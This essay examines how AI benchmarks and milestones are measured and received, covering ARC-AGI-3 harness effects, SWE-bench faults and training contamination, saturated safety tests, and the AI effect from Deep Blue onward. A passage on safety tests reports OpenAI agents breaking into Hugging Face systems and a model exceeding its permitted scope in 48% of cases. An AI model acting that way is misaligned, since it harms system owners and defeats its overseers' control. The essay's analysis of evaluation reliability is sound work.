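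Chess skill would be stronger evidence of reasoning if language models played the way people do. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* claims that language models rely on pattern recognition instead of brute-force calculation, and that the written thoughts of its Gemini 3 models refer to familiar ideas such as pawn structure. These written thoughts are limited evidence, because they may not fully reflect how the model chose its move.

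Training in reasoning generally seems to help with chess, so a language model's chess rating is better evidence of general ability than a chess engine's. But the exceptions are too large to infer a language model's general ability from its chess rating, or the reverse, with confidence.

### One model with two scores

A model's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, the software and rules that determine what the model can see, do and remember during the test. Results on ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the ARC-AGI tests, show how much the harness can affect a score.

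In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries (compaction).

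| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no extended reasoning than on the Standard harness with the maximum amount. The highest score also cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard result.

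OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

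ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares developers' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is arguably a fairer comparison with human players, who can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. It is less useful for ranking models if their developers' memory features differ in quality.

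Comparing scores from different harnesses can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness, a difference TNW admits its own launch coverage left out. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

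The human level also depends on its definition. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that machines would keep needing more exploration than people.

Astra's results on these games are stronger evidence of an ability than computers' wins at chess were. The games are unfamiliar, and Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up as it played, which is much closer to the exploration and planning that the test is meant to measure. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any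 human skill as efficiently as a person can.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A score also depends on the answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, the key is a set of programs that test whether a model has fixed a bug. In early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

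- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", although the description never mentioned that name. A programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail by giving the function another name.

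The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible and the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. This limit on scores may explain most of the apparent slowdown in AI progress.

Models could pass some faulty benchmark problems if they had already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them mentioned when the software project had introduced a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for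 one task when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two errors may partly cancel out in the total score, but they still make it much less informative.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Automated checks with a final human review found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

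The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. That is 56 more than the number of sound tasks if the lower count of broken tasks is right, and 105 more if the higher count is right, so the model must have passed at least that many broken tasks. Some tests let incomplete fixes through, but by either count there were too few of these to explain all the extra passes. Models may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them from training.

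### Why better scores may not mean more economic output

A model can improve on a valid test without becoming much more useful at work. Epoch AI has argued that benchmark makers underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2016, language model researchers did not expect their models to do economically useful tasks, so they had little reason to pay for realistic tests and may have deliberately chosen cheap, simple ones.

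This partly explains why older benchmarks are a poor guide to performance at work. Another reason is that benchmarks need tasks that can be scored automatically. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when judges considered the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer cannot easily score. Employees also know a lot about their company and past projects. The people in METR's tests lack this knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

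Even an apparently economic measure can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses paid freelance programming jobs. A higher fee should usually mean more hours of work, but METR reports that the fee did not predict whether a model would fail. METR's author says they do not know why.

Cost can also delay practical use, so the economic effect of a record may come well after the record. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, but that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years.

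According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five respondents to a US survey of 1,106 employed adults said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. The survey does not measure AI's effect on economic output.

Second Thoughts proposes defining milestones by real tasks instead, such as doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house, working as an executive assistant or resolving requests on open-source software projects. But real work changes as AI improves. Once AI can resolve the easy software requests, people will use it to clear them, and only the harder ones will remain. The share of open requests that AI can resolve could then stay near zero however good it becomes. Counting how many completed requests AI resolved without help would avoid this problem, but that measures all the AI tools in use and cannot test a new model.

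Using a fixed set of requests would keep the test the same. The essay describes two likely problems with this: someone would need a new way to judge the solutions, and the answers might leak into training data. Both occurred with SWE-bench Verified, which used essentially this approach.

### Tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model is safe to release. If a model with a dangerous ability would score above some threshold, a score well below that threshold is evidence that the model lacks the ability. A saturated test cannot provide that evidence, because a perfect score shows that a model can do everything on the test but gives no upper limit on what else it can do.

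OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and says this is the limit of what the test can measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. A much more dangerous model could not score higher than Astra, so a safety assessment based on ExploitBench alone could not tell the two apart. Willison lists scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol on another test, ExploitGym, which could still distinguish Astra from a stronger attacker.

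METR's time horizons have a similar limit. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success on tasks of different lengths, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one model could handle 20-hour tasks and another 60-hour tasks, both might complete nearly everything in the collection, and METR would have to guess how far apart they were.

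Errors in the task lengths add uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting for them might reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but that the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. An estimate of 16 hours could therefore fall to about 11 hours, or to less than seven. In a safety assessment, the risk is instead that a model far beyond the longest tasks has abilities that no task in the collection would reveal.

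Low scores can also give false reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. A poor harness could hide a dangerous ability in the same way, and so could tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use. Testers who want to rule out an ability therefore need to give the model the best tools and memory an attacker could realistically provide.

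Tests of harmful behaviour can saturate at zero. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI created a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%.

A model may sometimes misbehave even if it never did so in the test. If it misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent runs, its chance of never doing so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which is roughly 5% after 60 clean runs and 1% after 300. The limit applies only to situations like those in the test.

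## How milestones are expected and received

Researchers and chess players were making predictions about a computer champion forty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Many also had a view of what kind of machine it would have to be, and that view strongly shaped their reactions to the match.

### Forecasts about chess

AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had given the text as a talk in November 1957. He also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements (Conversable Economist,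 *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Only the chess prediction had a clear test, because the others depended on what people counted as important, beautiful or "most".

Simon admitted in the talk that he had few successful programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one found proofs of theorems, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play basic chess. If the chess programs of 1957 played at a rating of about 800, they would have had to gain about 190 points a year to reach Deep Blue's estimated 2725 in ten years, but they gained an average of about 48 points a year up to 1997.

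Simon explained his mistake in a February 1996 New York Times report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He had expected programs to catch up with people by being selective about which moves to examine, and had not understood that they would do so through brute-force calculation. A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at the forecast because he knew too much about chess to believe it.

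In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the time, 3½–1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

Later forecasts missed in both directions. According to Scientific American (1990), Kasparov replied "No way" when asked at a January 1988 press conference whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. In February 1990, Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted in the magazine Compute! (1990) that a computer would be world champion within four years, but it took a little over seven. Adams missed by three years and Simon by thirty, but Adams was forecasting over a much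 shorter period. The wait was about 1.8 times as long as Adams expected and four times as long as Simon expected.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought that programs that could do so would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play by saying that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Unlike Simon, who was wrong about when and how a computer would reach the top, Hofstadter was wrong about what the task required.

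### Reactions to Deep Blue

The first big reaction came in 1996, when Kasparov lost one game to Deep Blue but won the match. Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk* called the lost game "species-defining" and noted that the New York Times ran the news on page A32. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov wrote that the game gave him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Deep Blue had offered a pawn with no obvious way to win it back, a move he considered wonderful and extremely human. Most commentators were relieved when he won the match, but a column in Science Musings (1996) also detected unease in their writing.

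The 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue made front pages everywhere, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). The essay focuses less on the deciding game, which Kasparov lost after playing his opening moves in the wrong order, than on the second. In that game, Kasparov steered towards a blocked position with few immediate threats to calculate, where a person's feel for the board should have been an advantage. Deep Blue gradually outplayed him anyway, and one grandmaster commentator could not say where Kasparov had gone wrong.

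Kasparov spoke of the "hand of God", hinting that someone at IBM had intervened, but the essayist saw no evidence of this. After the match, Kasparov said that he was scared when he saw something well beyond his understanding. He was admiring in 1996 and suspicious in 1997 for the same reason, which was that Deep Blue had played a kind of chess he thought only people could play.

The essayist concluded that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test for chess because grandmasters said they would have taken it for a human player. In Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. The comparison is loose, because the grandmasters knew who was playing and nobody could question Deep Blue. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had pointed out after the 1996 match that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white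 one. The essay's forecast was calmer than its title: a more general intelligence might take decades, and machine self-awareness perhaps centuries.

Deep Blue's match against the world chess champion was tied with one game left when David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote *How Hard Is Chess*. He called Deep Blue an intellectual milestone but said that it had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. People need a mind to do arithmetic, but a calculator shows that it can be done without one, and he thought Deep Blue showed the same about chess. He also asked why it mattered when a computer beat the champion, since one could already beat almost all of his readers.

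In the 1996 New York Times report, Simon said that Deep Blue did think, because it discarded useless moves much as a person does. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, disagreed. He called chess mathematically trivial, since every position has a best move, and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings. By then he ranked music and literature above chess because they deal with emotion and mortality.

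In October 1997 Hofstadter organised a series of public symposia on whether computers were approaching human creativity, with chess and Go among the subjects, according to Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*. But in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responds to Deep Blue's very good chess with "so what?", saying that its success explains nothing about how people play.

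### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known description around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. In *CV*, Tesler complains that people usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which turns his point into one about a research field.

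In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck described a paradox in which other disciplines absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. For example, when a program that reads handwriting becomes ordinary office equipment, people stop thinking of it as AI, and this can happen without anyone feeling threatened.

People can also drop a test for a good reason. Hofstadter's change of mind fits Tesler's description, but he also had new information. He had believed that only a generally intelligent program could beat the best chess players, and Deep Blue, whose workings were known, was a counterexample. If he had kept the test, he would have had to credit Deep Blue with general intelligence, though it could only choose chess moves.

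An honest revision should explain how the machine passed without the ability the test was meant to detect, as Deep Blue did by searching through millions of positions. It should also name what is missing clearly enough for someone to check, as Davis's question about the bishop does. Hofstadter's remark that music and writing "require a soul" is harder to check, although he added that he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature of artistic quality, which commits him to taking such a result seriously.

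An objection to a new AI result should be one that the critic would also apply to people. The Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin describes a common response to new results, that the machine is only imitating and matching patterns (Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). People also learn by imitation and rely on flawed shortcuts, so if imitation rules out intelligence, it rules out much of human intelligence too.

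### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

People who are impressed by AI often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts. Spelled out, the accusation runs:

1. Critics say that only an intelligent machine could do a certain task.
2. A machine does the task.
3. The critics deny that the machine is intelligent and name a harder task.
4. The same thing happens with one task after another.
5. Therefore no result would satisfy the critics, and their denials can be ignored.

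Some critics, such as Hofstadter, treated championship chess as a sign of general intelligence, but others did not. Searle's objection was about consciousness, so no chess result could have answered it, and Gelernter rejected the inference from chess to intelligence before he knew who had won. Neither changed his standard after the result, although a standard that no performance can meet is of no use for judging a benchmark. Simon, who had predicted the milestone, accepted it when machines came close to reaching it.

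Critics as a group can seem to change their standard even if no individual does. Suppose ten people each name a different task as their test of intelligence. When a machine passes the first task, one of them concedes and nine do not. Reporters looking for a sceptic will quote one of the nine, who names another task. After several rounds, the sceptics seem to have retreated from one task to the next, though everyone who conceded did so when they had said they would.

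The conclusion doesn't follow even if the same people do keep revising their tests. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, offers an innocent explanation: some problems become clear only gradually, as solving one part shows what the rest consists of. Engineers had to build cars that could stay in lane and drive in traffic before they could discover that people would disable them by putting traffic cones on the hood, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Similarly, nobody could be sure that chess didn't require general intelligence until a program without it played well.

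This reply is reasonable, but a critic could use it to excuse any number of revisions. If failing a test counts against machines, passing it has to count in their favour. Davis overlooked this in his review. He argued that Kasparov's victory in 1996 proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the value of abstract thought, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game and found Deep Blue's weaknesses. He then added that the point would stand even if a later program overcame this ability. By Bayes' rule, if a win for Kasparov makes the claim more likely, a loss must make it less likely. Abstract thought may still be essential for other things, but then the 1996 result was not much evidence for that either.

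The essay on gradually revealed problems holds up better because it lists what the tests of its day left out. Those tests required no background knowledge, and a qualified person could finish each part in a few minutes without revising. Models have since completed METR software tasks that take people far longer than a few minutes, so anyone who accepted that list should now think machines are closer to general ability. The complaint about background knowledge still stands, since METR likens the people in its tests to new hires.

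The same questions apply to the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on its unfamiliar games when it could use OpenAI's memory features, yet ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This looks like step three of the accusation, but François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, had already written in December 2024 that passing one would not amount to AGI. His standard was instead that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

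ARC Prize therefore did not change its standard after seeing Astra's score. Replacing a saturated version of the test with a new one is consistent with Chollet's standard, because each new version that people can solve and models can't proves that such tasks still exist. ARC Prize would have to concede that models had met the standard if it searched for a fourth kind of puzzle and kept finding that models solved everything people could. The standard's weakness is that nobody can prove that no such task exists, so someone would have to decide how long to search before conceding.

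One objection to treating the games as proof of general intelligence is that they have fixed rules and definite goals. Researchers can test whether Astra's success depended on these by giving a model work in which the goal is unclear or changes. The objection that Astra needed special memory features is weaker, since human players have memories too. Astra also explored more efficiently than ARC Prize had expected of a machine, so its result should raise ARC Prize's estimate of how general the model is, even if it falls well short of showing AGI.

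### Experiments on what makes people human

Monin and the psychologist Erik Santoro looked for a related reaction in ordinary people. Their 2023 paper, also called *The AI Effect*, reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with 20 human attributes. They thought people shared ten with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. In a survey of 200 people, respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, with a small gap on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

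Half of another group of about 800 people then read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. All rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Readers of the AI article rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than readers of the tree article did. Further experiments tested other explanations, including the possibility that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. In one, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

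Simmons reports the direction of the shift but not its size. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so a significant shift could still be small.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to downgrade the shared attributes, but they did not. They considered logic as essential to being human as the others did. This finding bears most closely on Tesler's remark, and it counts against it. If people stop valuing an ability once machines have it, those who read about AI should have considered logic and language less essential.

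The experiments measured beliefs about people, and no participant named a test of intelligence, saw a machine pass it and then rejected the test. A critic of ARC-AGI-3 might be similarly inclined to see humans as unique, but their criticism of its games might still be right. The results may also be out of date. Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use these models routinely still feel threatened.

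Research on art measures more directly how people judge a machine's work. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, in which participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also saw it as less creative and felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

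A similar experiment could help separate the AI effect from honest revision. Researchers could show people the same mathematical proof or exam answers, attributed to either a person or a machine, and ask how good the work is. The attribution should not affect the ratings, so a difference would be a sign of bias. If researchers instead asked what else the author could do, people could reasonably give different answers for a person and a machine, because a person who passes the bar exam usually has other skills that a model may lack.

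### Recent forecasts and their outcomes

Recent forecasts have also missed in both directions, but on benchmarks experts have often expected too little. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one problem set. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One problem set is limited evidence, but the error resembles Karpathy's in 2011, when he doubted that CIFAR-10 systems would get far beyond 80% accuracy.

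A forecast can be far off on a score but close on timing. The median expert predicted 14%, and the actual score was 33%, which triples the odds of a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the odds doubled every five to six months, a pace at which they would triple in about nine months. At the pace of FrontierMath Tier 4, they would triple in two to three months. The median expert may therefore have been off by less than a year.

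Forecasts of broader milestones have gone the other way. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later, to August 2028, while scores on mathematics and puzzle benchmarks rose very quickly. Nobody knows yet whether the earlier or later date is more accurate. The later date is only a revised opinion, and different people may have been forecasting.

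These two patterns are compatible. A benchmark forecast concerns one score, whereas the Metaculus question requires a single system to meet several conditions, including a Turing test and a video game, so the date depends on the last condition to be met. Models can improve faster than expected on most tasks while forecasters become less confident about the last condition, or about whether anyone will run the required tests. Simon and Newell's chess forecast didn't have the second problem, because someone was certain to test it.

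### What makes a result a milestone?

The famous results each seem to have a named opponent, a single date, a clear win or loss, and a task that people respect. The table compares two of them with CIFAR-100 and FrontierMath Tier 4.

| | Named opponent | Single date | Clear win or loss | Respected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Kasparov | May 1997 | Yes | Yes |
| Go | Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Yes | Yes |
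| CIFAR-100 | None | None | No | No |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None | September 2026 | Partly | Yes |

Chess and Go differ from CIFAR-100 on every feature, so the comparison fits the list but cannot show which features matter. Less famous results are more useful for that. When Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006, a computer had again defeated a world champion on a known date, and by then there was much better evidence that programs were stronger than human players. Yet the 2006 match is far less famous than the 1997 one, so being first seems to matter more than being conclusive.

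The opponent's standing matters too. Few people outside chess remember Deep Thought's victories over Larsen in 1988 and Levy in 1989, although each had a named opponent, a date and a clear result.

Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue come closest to a controlled comparison, because the game and the human player were the same and the 1996 machine was an earlier version of the one that won in 1997. The New York Times put Kasparov's first lost game, in 1996, on page A32, while his loss of the 1997 match made front pages. The difference was that in 1996 he still had five games to recover. One newspaper's layout and one essayist's description of the coverage are weak evidence, but they suggest that people wait for a final result.

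A date and a clear result are not enough to make a milestone. The Netflix prize had both, as well as a million dollars, but its winners had to reach a percentage target rather than beat a person. In the 1996 New York Times report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be now that a computer had beaten Kasparov in a game. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited. AlphaGo beat Lee at Go twenty years later. Tax software is useful to far more people than a Go program, but it has no comparable milestone.

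The list leaves out publicity. IBM and DeepMind arranged public matches and had good reason to invite reporters. Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive, gave newspapers a quotable line when he described the 1997 match as the world's best chess player against Garry Kasparov. A new record on CIFAR-100, by contrast, usually appeared as one row of a table in a technical paper. The public's apparent taste in milestones may therefore partly reflect which events companies chose to stage.

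FrontierMath is a harder test of the list because it has only some of the features. People respect research mathematics, and the milestone has a date because Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. But there was no human opponent, and the score had risen in many steps. Few people can follow the problems, though this may not matter much. Most people who knew that Kasparov had lost could not have followed his games either, but they could understand who had won. If the list is right, the saturation of FrontierMath should become better known than that of CIFAR-100 and much less well known than Kasparov's defeat, but it is too recent to tell.

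News coverage reflects what editors considered important rather than what the public remembers. A better test would be to survey people about which of these results they had heard of and roughly when each happened. If people who had never followed chess could date Kasparov's defeat but not Kramnik's, that would support the idea that being first matters.

### Can frequent releases hide large changes?

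If people notice only single events, they may overlook progress that arrives in small steps. OpenAI released at least six models between November 2025 and September 2026, or about one every two months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each release would gain about 2.3 points. On a test with the original ARC-AGI's slope, that gain would raise a score from 50% to 62%, while a full year's progress would raise it from 50% to 95%.

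Suppose someone tries each new model on 20 fresh tasks of that kind. On average, the old model would complete about ten and the next one about twelve. By chance, the newer model would do no better about a quarter of the time, so they could easily conclude that the release had changed nothing. Someone who skipped a year of releases would end up with the same model as the first person, but would see a rise from ten tasks to nineteen and could hardly miss it.

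This calculation concerns what people could detect, not what they notice. It fits Ho and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-5 seemed a smaller step than it was because so many models had come out since GPT-4. But frequent releases also keep AI in the news, which may have the opposite effect. Monin thinks constant reports of new achievements have probably strengthened the reaction he and Santoro measured, though in their summary the two raise the possibility that people will get used to them.

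Chess programs had also improved in small steps, but few people outside the field read the rating lists that tracked them. Anyone who had not followed chess programs since Levy won his bet in 1978 would have seen nearly two decades of progress at once when Kasparov lost.
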